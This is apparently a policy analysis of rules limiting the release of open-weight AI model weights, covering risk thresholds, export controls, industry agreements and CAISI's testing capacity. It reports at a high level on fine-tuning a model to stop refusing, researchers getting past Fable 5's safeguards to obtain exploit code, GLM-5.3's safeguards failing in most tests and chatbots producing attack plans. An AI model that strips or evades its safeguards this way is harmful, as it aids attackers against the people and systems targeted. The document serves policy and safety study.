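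OpenAI applied this test to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could train the model further but could not build one like it from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none of them, with little loss of general ability. They also trained it to solve biology problems with a web browser and, separately, to solve hacking challenges.

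They compared the altered model with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests, and did worse on the other three and in cybersecurity.

After hostile training, gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, and in tests by the nonprofit SecureBio it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. But OpenAI had not given the rival models the same training, which would probably have narrowed the gap. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added minimal risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

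The experiment is a good template for the tests behind a release threshold, since it sets refusals aside. It also gives a reason for caution about filtering training data, because OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biological data and found no substantial effect on the model's performance in biology. Removing the data altogether might work better.

However, matching o3's score on a test doesn't make a public model equally safe. A version of o3 without refusals represents the most an attacker could get from the hosted service by getting past its refusals. A real attacker would also risk losing the account, and OpenAI could block the method that worked, but someone with the weights faces neither obstacle.

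Small increases can also accumulate, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. Suppose the best public model scores 50 on a test of weapons knowledge, experts consider 65 dangerous, and a developer may publish any model that scores no more than 5 points above the best public one. Four successive releases, each 4 points better than the last, would all be allowed and would raise the best public score to 66.

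Congress could prevent this by excluding other AI models from the existing risk, as the FRONTIER Act does. American developers might then have to withhold a model even when a foreign equivalent was already public. Counting public models would avoid that pointless restraint but would permit the slow climb to 66. A reasonable compromise would be a fixed ceiling that officials could lift for a model only if an equivalent, and not merely a close model, was already public.

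Under either route, how dangerous a release appears depends on which models it is compared with, but a private agreement is easier to abuse. Members that wanted fewer free rivals could compare each new model with weak ones, which would make almost any release look dangerous.

The result for gpt-oss also does not settle how much risk releasing later models would add. Publishing the weights of Claude Mythos in April 2026, for example, would have added far more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones. That uncertainty is a reason to wait, because a release cannot be undone.

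### The cost of waiting

Delay can also do lasting damage if users switch to other countries' models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) observes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and argues that the United States should build safer ones or lose this market to China. American Action Forum reports that developers have made more than 113,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family, more than from Meta's and Google's models combined. Brookings argues that people around the world will adopt the best models, whatever their origin, unless governments put up trade barriers. Techdirt compares the position these models could hold to that of Linux, the free operating system that became part of the foundation of the internet. A country whose models reach that position might keep it for a long time.

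Restricting open weights could also reduce safety, because users may end up with less secure models if American developers withhold theirs. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier than American ones to hijack or trick into ignoring their safeguards.

A threshold that takes account of foreign releases would partly answer this objection, because American developers could publish whatever was already available from China. But they could never publish a model that was clearly ahead in a dangerous field such as hacking, which overlaps with the programming skill that attracts many users. They would have to compete on price, reliability and safer capabilities. This is a stronger argument against a mandate than against an agreement, because a mandate would bind every American developer. Under an agreement, an American open-weight startup such as Reflection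 could decline to join and try to win those users, though its release could defeat the purpose of the agreement.

### Anthropic's reasons and Techdirt's criticism

Amodei agreed with much of the July letter. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and accepted that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He also opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wrote that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal.

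His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, whether or not it publishes the weights. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation. His second concern is misuse, for which he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He says testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest.

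Techdirt accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban on open-weight models while asking the government to ban the conditions that make good ones possible. It argues that if tests can catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. This argument is persuasive on misuse, but Amodei proposed the crackdown mainly to keep authoritarian states from catching up, which an American safety test would not prevent.

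Techdirt also warns that mandatory testing can become paperwork that only the largest companies can afford. Exempting less capable models would protect most startups and universities, but not a small company that had built a very capable model. A mandate would burden such a company more than an industry agreement, which it could decline to join. Congress could reduce the burden by paying for the tests.

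Anthropic and the letter's signatories disagree less than their public quarrel suggests. Neither wants to ban open-weight models as a category, and the signatories supported rigorous evaluation. The two sides differ over what should happen before anyone has been harmed, and Anthropic would require a test at that stage.

### Proposals to promote open weights

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute proposed using antitrust protection to get laboratories to publish more open-weight models. Laboratories that wanted to cooperate on security threats, including distillation, would receive what the Institute calls a safe harbor, though it is closer to antitrust immunity because it would protect them from liability. In return, they would commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. The Institute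 thinks developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies publish weights too irregularly for developers to plan around.

The proposal answers the objection that immunity would only help large companies suppress free competitors. It also allows for a release threshold, because a model that failed its evaluation would stay private. But a laboratory would accept the terms only if it valued the protection more than the sales it expected to lose, and the Institute acknowledges that the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. A fixed schedule would also pressure evaluators to approve a model on time, though Congress could let a laboratory publish an older or less capable model if the planned one failed.

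The House bill to promote American open models, Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act, offers no such trade. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) dates its introduction to August 27, five days before a subcommittee approved it. The bill would have the Commerce Department identify what keeps people from adopting American open models and work with companies to remove those barriers. The department would also assess models from foreign adversaries for censorship, weak safeguards, risks to Americans' data, and potential to aid chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. It would publish a comparison of those models with American ones.

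Representative Evans's office says the security assessments apply to foreign adversaries' models. An American model with the same capabilities would be just as dangerous once someone had removed its refusals. Congress would therefore have good reason to extend the assessments to American models and require them before release.

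## Who is bound: non-signatories, open-source developers and foreign laboratories

A restraint on publishing weights stops working once someone it does not bind publishes an equivalent model. Its value therefore depends on who is likely to publish next. In late 2026 that is usually a Chinese company, and neither an American statute nor an agreement among American developers would bind it.

### Who publishes near the frontier

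Members of the Frontier Model Forum are the most likely to sign an agreement, because they already share some safety information. Just Security lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), names Meta and four Chinese companies among the developers that publish weights. Meta also planned in August to publish the weights of a newer model, Muse Spark 1.2 (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).

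| Developers | Forum members | Weights near the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Private, though all but Anthropic have published weaker models |
| Amazon, Meta | Yes | Amazon published its Ergo model on December 1, 2026; Meta has announced plans |
| SpaceXAI | No | Private, though it has published older models |
| Nvidia, Reflection AI | No | Publish |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | No | Publish |

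An agreement among all six Forum members would restrain Amazon and Meta, while the other four would mostly be promising to do what they already do. Developers outside the Forum are not far behind its members. In an index that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces, the four highest-scoring models on September 1 were closed and the next four were open.

### The gain from binding a group of developers

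Let *S* be the set of developers that a restraint binds, and choose a level of dangerous capability. The gain from binding *S* is the extra time before anyone can download a model at that level:

gain(*S*) = date of the first equivalent open release by anyone outside *S* − date of the first such release with nobody bound

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka looked up the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

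Suppose a closed model crosses the release threshold today and these distances hold. A Chinese developer will publish an equivalent in about three months and an American developer in about six. If Congress binds every American developer, the Chinese release still comes at about three months, so the first open release is not delayed. If every Chinese developer is bound instead, the first open release is the American one at about six months, a delay of about three months.

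A slower Chinese release cycle would reverse this. The table below repeats the calculation for a Chinese lag of eight months. Both cases assume that a developer in a third country publishes an equivalent after ten months.

| Developers bound | Chinese lag of 3 months | Chinese lag of 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | First open release in month 3 | First open release in month 6 |
| All American | Month 3, gain 0 | Month 8, gain 2 |
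| All Chinese | Month 6, gain 3 | Month 6, gain 0 |
| All American and Chinese | Month 10, gain 7 | Month 10, gain 4 |

In both columns, binding both countries gains more than the sum of the gains from binding each alone. In the left-hand column, neither a mandate nor an agreement gains anything, because even binding every American developer achieves nothing there. In the right-hand column, a mandate would gain two months, but an agreement would gain only two weeks if an American startup that had not signed it published two weeks after Ergo's developer would have.

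Releases come in jumps, so the gain at any one capability level can differ from these round figures. On December 1, Ergo matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached by June 9. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Ergo, came out on November 4. Ignoring releases from third countries, a halt to Chinese releases would have delayed the first open model at Ergo's level by at least 27 days, or by more if an earlier Chinese model had already reached that level.

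The calculation also assumes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would keep their best weights private without any rule. Part of the reason for a mandate is that one of them might change its mind. If that company would otherwise publish its weights a month after crossing the threshold, a mandate would gain two months, even with today's Chinese competition.

Outsiders may also respond to the restraint. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised access without borders on June 13, the day after the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models. Z.ai must have trained the model before the restriction, but the restriction gave it a good reason to publish promptly.

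### An average score and a specific danger

A release threshold concerns a few dangerous skills, not the many that an overall index averages. In May, Barry's research group put open-weight models an average of four months behind closed ones overall, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model at cyberattacks, was six to seven months behind closed models in that skill.

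Even within cybersecurity, the lag depends on the task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as analysing an unfamiliar program for flaws, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. The lag in biology could be quite different.

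A longer lag gives defenders more time to repair their software. But the usefulness of restraining American developers depends on the gap between Chinese and American open-weight models, so a longer lag does not by itself make a restraint more useful. The cyber estimates don't measure that gap because they cover only the leading open-weight models, which are Chinese.

GLM-5.3 also shows how an outsider can undercut a unilateral restraint. Z.ai released it in August, about four months after Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), published by Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI reached a compatible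 result. GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions, for roughly $1,000 each. An American rule on weights would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing.

### What a mandate can do about outsiders

A government mandate can bind American companies that refuse to sign an industry agreement. It can also restrict foreign models where Americans download and run them. MacCarthy argues that a ban on models that fail a safety test could cover download platforms such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Moonshot could still publish a banned model, but American businesses would have trouble using it.

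These intermediaries currently have no such duty. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, points out that nobody is responsible for harm that may result from hosting or publishing open weights. It urges Congress to start extending software liability law to the distribution of models, but does not say how much checking platforms should have to do.

The usual objection to a ban is that copies spread around the world within minutes, so it would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy answers that people also break gun and copyright laws, yet those laws still do some good. He argues that a ban would push dangerous models onto the dark web, where ordinary companies don't shop. This answer is persuasive about casual misuse but weaker for a skilled attacker, who needs to find only one copy. In its commentary *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026),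 the law firm Mishcon de Reya likewise expects that restricting access will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

Cloud companies are probably a better place to intervene than download sites, at least for the largest models. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they fill 1.1 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, so most people who want to run it must rent servers. But a cloud company would have to know what its customers are running. It could compare their files with the digital fingerprint of a banned model, but even slight further training changes the fingerprint, and closer inspection would intrude on customers with confidential data.

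Hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. An attacker can also rent servers from a company outside US jurisdiction at any time.

MacCarthy would require every imported model, open or closed, to comply with American safety rules as a condition of access to the US market. Developers that give their models away may lose little if they are shut out, because free downloads earn them nothing directly. However, *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a Chinese strategy of giving the weights away and selling the products around them. A company that wanted to sell those products to Americans might submit its models for testing first, though one that earned its money elsewhere could ignore the condition.

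### What an agreement can do about outsiders

Members of an agreement have no authority over anyone else, but they can put conditions in their own contracts, for example by forbidding customers to publish a model trained on their outputs. Such terms are hard to enforce against a laboratory in China that hides its identity. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing Kimi K3.

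Members could apply more pressure by refusing to deal. Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the Forum and run large cloud businesses, so together they could deny computing power to a developer that published dangerous weights, or refuse to host its model. The developer would then sue over a group boycott, and *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) would weigh against the members. In that case, the Supreme Court held that dress designers had acted unlawfully by agreeing not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, even if the copying was itself wrongful. The Court also objected that the guild was acting as an "extra-governmental agency" with its own tribunals. AI companies that jointly cut off the publisher of a distilled model would be doing something similar.

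For this reason, the statute outlined earlier does not give refusals to deal antitrust immunity. A law that lets officials order a cloud company to drop a model has the same effect with less room for abuse. Without an agreement, each cloud company can usually decide for itself what to host.

Inducements carry less legal risk. Members could offer testing tools or warnings about newly discovered dangers to any developer that keeps to the threshold. Just Security notes that the Schiff–Banks bill would protect smaller developers as well as Forum members, so a startup could join without hiring a large legal team. Foreign companies could join too, but an American statute would not shield any member, American or foreign, from European or Chinese competition law.

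An agreement that covered hosted access as well as weights might also slow outsiders without binding them, by making distillation harder. According to Just Security, Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, is studying whether limiting new models to trusted partners at first could rebuild part of the American lead. If this delay added two months to the Chinese lag, the first open release in the example above would move from month three to month five. Every American company with a comparable model would have to take part, because Chinese laboratories could otherwise distil the model of a company that didn't.

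### Where export controls still work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help with open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints". It begins with the Commerce Department's June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which covered only foreign users. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The directive was crude, but it took effect immediately because Anthropic controlled the servers, and Commerce could not have shut off GLM-5.2 in the same way.

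Governments can intervene earlier by limiting the supply of computing power, which a laboratory needs to produce weights. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. On November 16 the Commerce Department added controls on advanced chips and on certain foreign data centres that provide computing power remotely, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

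Chip controls could make a domestic mandate more useful. If they slowed Chinese laboratories enough, American companies would become the first to publish at each new level, as in the right-hand column of the table, and a rule that bound them would delay publication. But the controls don't affect models that Chinese laboratories have already trained, and a laboratory can partly make up for scarce chips with better training methods.

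Other controls apply to particular companies. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts what exporters may send to a named foreign organisation. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to get American chips, but it would not stop Moonshot from publishing weights or Americans from downloading them.

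Export controls can encourage developers to publish their models, because the controls generally exempt published models, as the rescinded 2025 rule did. *Fable & Mythos, Export Control, and the Case for Openness*, from inno3, therefore suggests that developers who want foreign customers may turn to open weights, which officials cannot switch off. Congress could remove that incentive by applying the same danger threshold to hosted and published models.

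### Small developers, academics and people who adapt models

Size exemptions protect small companies from rules written for large ones. Amodei defended them in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, saying that California's SB 53 exempts companies below $500 million in annual revenue. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose measures that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. The exemption is less complete than he suggested, because any developer that trains a model above the law's compute threshold must still publish a report on it and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

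SB 53 is mainly about disclosure, so a gap in its coverage means the public gets less information. The same gap in a limit on releasing weights could defeat the rule, because anyone can download a startup's model as easily as Amazon's. Exemptions should therefore depend on the capabilities of a developer's models rather than the developer's revenue.

Amodei also favours lighter tests for models behind the frontier. This makes sense for pacing, which aims to slow whoever is ahead, but it works poorly for limiting the release of weights. Even the best open-weight models are behind the frontier, and a model three months behind can still exceed a fixed danger threshold. Amodei partly addresses this by supporting tests of open-weight models as they approach the frontier.

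Universities and nonprofits are easier to exempt. Lambert lists several groups, including the research institute Ai2 and the nonprofit EleutherAI, that publish their training data and code along with the weights so that others can replicate the work. They have much less computing power than the companies in the first table, so a compute trigger of 10²⁶ operations would probably not apply to them.

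People who adapt someone else's model are harder to regulate. Training Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on another billion tokens takes 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹, or about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/16,000 of the computation used in the original training. A law that counts only the new training would therefore cover almost no one who adapts a model, but if it also counts the original training, a student who adapts a frontier model for a class project could become a regulated developer.

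Congress could instead judge an adapted model by the capability the adaptation adds. Two days after the June directive, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Lawfare. If the city added no dangerous capability, stopping the release would protect nobody, because Qwen was already public. Someone who trained a public model on detailed pathogen data might add a great deal of dangerous capability. A mandate could cover that person with a general prohibition, but an industry agreement could not, because the thousands of people who adapt models will never sign one.

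### What talks with China could add

In the coverage table, an American mandate alone does not delay the first open release if the Chinese lag is three months. If China bound its own developers too, the mandate would delay that release from month six to month ten. The mandate would also give American negotiators something to offer, because Beijing has little reason to restrain Moonshot while Amazon and Meta remain free to publish.

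In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the Chinese government wants both and has yet to decide how to balance them. Uren reported the same month that the government was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. China might do this to keep valuable technology from its rivals, but the restrictions would stop or slow the release of open-weight models whatever the motive.

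MacCarthy thinks the United States and China can cooperate where their common interest is clear, narrow and technical, and cites their joint work against child pornography networks and scam centres. A limit on releasing weights that would help someone build a biological weapon fits that description better than a limit on weights that would help someone hack, because both governments want hacking ability for themselves. He adds that the United States weakens its bargaining position by leaving open models out of its safety reviews. If it included them, it could offer Chinese companies access to the American market in return for compliance.

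The talks could first address a notice period before developers publish weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and released its weights on July 27, according to Sharma. That left 11 days to look for dangerous capabilities, but Britain's AISI planned to test the model only after the weights were public. If both governments required developers to give testers access before publication and wait for the results, officials could act before an irreversible release.

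Only governments can make this bargain. American companies could invite Chinese laboratories to join a private agreement, but they could not offer market access or relief from export controls in return, and a Chinese laboratory could not promise to keep the agreement if its government ordered otherwise. Even a bargain between Washington and Beijing would work only until a developer in a third country caught up, so the two governments would need to bring in other countries before then.

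## Speed and technical knowledge

Amodei complains that governments are slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree, but he still wants a mandate. Supporters of an industry agreement share the complaint, but argue that if companies act quickly and understand the models, companies should decide which weights to withhold.

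Speed can mean the time it takes to set up the arrangement, to apply it to a particular model, or to revise the threshold as models and defences change. A government can take years to set up the arrangement and only hours to apply it, as the Commerce Department showed in June 2026.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

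Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials learned of this through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

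At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

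The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that weaker models could find them too. In its later tests, every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. It also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

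Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26, Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. In the letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), he credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on the risks. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned before Fable 5, though only for this group. On June 30, 18 days after imposing the controls, Lutnick withdrew them for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests.

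The government acted within three days of the launch, but its order about foreigners also cut off Americans, including people using the models to defend their own systems.

### Whether hosted access is an export

Commerce could move this fast because it used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation covering items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown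 finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything, since the weights never left its servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Its 2025 rule on model weights placed no new restrictions on hosted access, as BIS explained at the time. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought Commerce lacked the power to do so.

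Commerce's best argument is that hosted access lets foreign laboratories distil a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough to make access an export. Export rules do not treat showing a foreigner a finished program as an export of its source code, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the code from the program. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considers another theory, that some of a model's answers are controlled technology because they help people build controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. That might justify blocking those answers, but it is a weaker basis for blocking all foreign use.

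A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, and the legal question remains open.

### Why the same order fails once weights are public

Commerce would have a better legal case for controlling weights than for controlling hosted access. Weights are the technology itself, as Rozenshtein points out, and sending the files abroad looks much more like an ordinary export than answering a prompt does. But Commerce largely loses this authority when a developer publishes the weights, because the export rule exempts published software and technology (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*).

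Commerce could change that rule. It already makes an exception for computer files that let a machine tool produce a firearm, which remain controlled even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for weights above a release threshold would give officials a clear basis for stopping a planned publication. Without one, a developer could argue that the rule exempts posting the weights.

Changing the rule would not retrieve copies already made. If Anthropic had posted Fable 5's weights on June 9, people around the world would have had three days to download them before the letter arrived. They would effectively have had Mythos 5 as well, because the two products shared a model and Fable 5's classifiers would have remained on Anthropic's servers.

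Officials therefore have to act before publication, when the question is also easier to answer. The June dispute was about how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, which is hard to settle because people keep finding new ways around them. A decision about publishing weights depends only on the model's capabilities. Anthropic knew at launch that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. With that evidence, an official could have decided before June 9 to refuse permission to publish the weights.

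Another episode that month is a better precedent for limiting the release of weights. Mayer Brown describes a second developer, evidently OpenAI, that showed its new models to officials before launch and, at their request, released them first to a small group of trusted partners. The government intervened before general release without needing an order. But the developer cooperated voluntarily, and officials could not have counted on a company determined to publish to do so.

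### How quickly companies can agree

A single developer can decide to withhold its weights in an afternoon, but agreeing with rivals takes longer. Stan reports that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks when its policy chief confirmed the work in mid-September. The companies had not announced any common limits by then. Antitrust risk may partly explain why they were slow, but several weeks is at least a rough guide to how long competitors need just to start such work.

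Companies can move faster than the government on technical questions. By June 30, Anthropic had begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The first two criteria would also be useful for judging model weights. But agreeing on a scale is much easier than agreeing to withhold a product that scores too high.

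A binding agreement would also have to wait for Congress to exempt it from antitrust law. Congress passed the cybersecurity exemption in 2015, 20 months after the agencies issued their guidance, and it has not enacted an exemption for AI in the 19 months since the Law Reform Institute drafted one. The bills for a mandate have stalled too, so neither route has an advantage in getting new legislation passed.

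Using Section 708 of the Defense Production Act requires no new legislation, but its use during the COVID-19 pandemic shows how long an antitrust-immune agreement can take to set up, even in an emergency. President Trump delegated the necessary powers on March 27, 2020. In May, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) proposed an agreement on medical supplies in the Federal Register (2020), the government's official journal, and wanted it in effect "as soon as possible". The dates below come from the Federal Register's *Plan of Action To Establish a National Strategy* (2020).

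| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | FEMA proposes the agreement, with the Attorney General's approval to consult industry | 0 |
| May 21 | Public meeting | 9 |
| June 5 | Comment period closes, after 34 comments | 24 |
| August 17 | FEMA publishes the agreement | 97 |
| October 13 | First meeting to carry it out | 154 |
| December 8 | FEMA publishes the first plan of action, for protective equipment such as masks and gloves | 210 |

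The agreement operated through plans of action, and companies that joined this plan got an antitrust defence for developing and carrying it out. The plan came about seven months after FEMA's proposal, in the middle of a pandemic.

A seven-month process would be too slow for model weights if it started only when a model crossed the threshold. Given the gaps Raschka measured, both a Chinese and an American developer would have published an equivalent model by then.

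Public consultation took little of the time. Comments closed on day 24, and most of the remaining six months was spent on drafting, legal review and waiting for the next meeting. Officials and developers could do much of this work before any model crossed the threshold, using the COVID-19 agreement as a template. They could also reuse an agreement once they had one. FEMA's agreement was meant to last five years, and the agency was still adding to it in February 2022, when its *Plan of Action To Establish a National Strategy* (2022) set out a further plan for healthcare supply chains.

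Even then, developers could not just phone one another about a new model. Under the protective equipment plan, a FEMA official had to call or approve every meeting at which members made decisions. A similar rule would slow an agreement on weights by days or weeks, though the delay would matter less if members promised not to publish until the group had met.

### Who understands the models

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else. They chose the training data, and they can examine and retrain the models whenever they like. They can also quickly assign many people to a problem. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

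But developers also miss things. Anthropic had its own staff, the US and British governments and several private organisations test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours, and Amazon's researchers still found a bypass within days of the launch. Outsiders use different methods and are less attached to the product. Some also have specialist knowledge that an AI company may lack, such as the biology expertise of SecureBio, which tested OpenAI's gpt-oss.

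The American government's main source of such expertise is CAISI, which is small but well regarded. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. It puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million this year, and reports that Britain's AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The documents released with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's two models list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, but the difference in resources is a plausible explanation for the gap.

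Testing weights properly would stretch that budget. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. If CAISI spent that much on every model, its budget would cover 15 models a year and leave nothing for salaries. A bill in the House would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, and an earlier draft proposed $100 million. Anthropic has also offered computing power for government tests, but CAISI would then depend on a company whose models it examines.

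CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, which Representative Khanna (2026) complained about in a letter to Lutnick. By November the centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026), still had no permanent leader.

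CAISI has also stopped publishing its findings. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that the centre had published more than 40 evaluations before officials halted publication in June, pending a new framework that would give security agencies a larger role. Those agencies may be good at judging cyberattacks, but keeping the evaluations secret prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in them.

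The government also has limited access to models. CAISI tests them under voluntary agreements, and developers have no legal duty to follow its advice. Testing a model before its weights are released also requires more than an ordinary account. To repeat the hostile training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss, testers need either the weights or a secure way to retrain the model on the developer's computers. In June, Anthropic offered early access to its models and safeguards, along with staff to work beside the evaluators. Congress could require every developer to provide the same before publishing the weights of any model above a compute threshold.

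Other parts of the government can help with simpler tests, such as checking whether a chatbot's safeguards fail. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that in November, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed plans for attacks. Judging how much a model would add to an attacker's abilities is harder and generally takes people who know the weapon in question.

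### Keeping the threshold up to date

A release threshold ages whether officials or companies set it. Compute triggers age in two directions at once. Suppose that better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take, after *t* years,

10²⁶ / 3ᵗ operations

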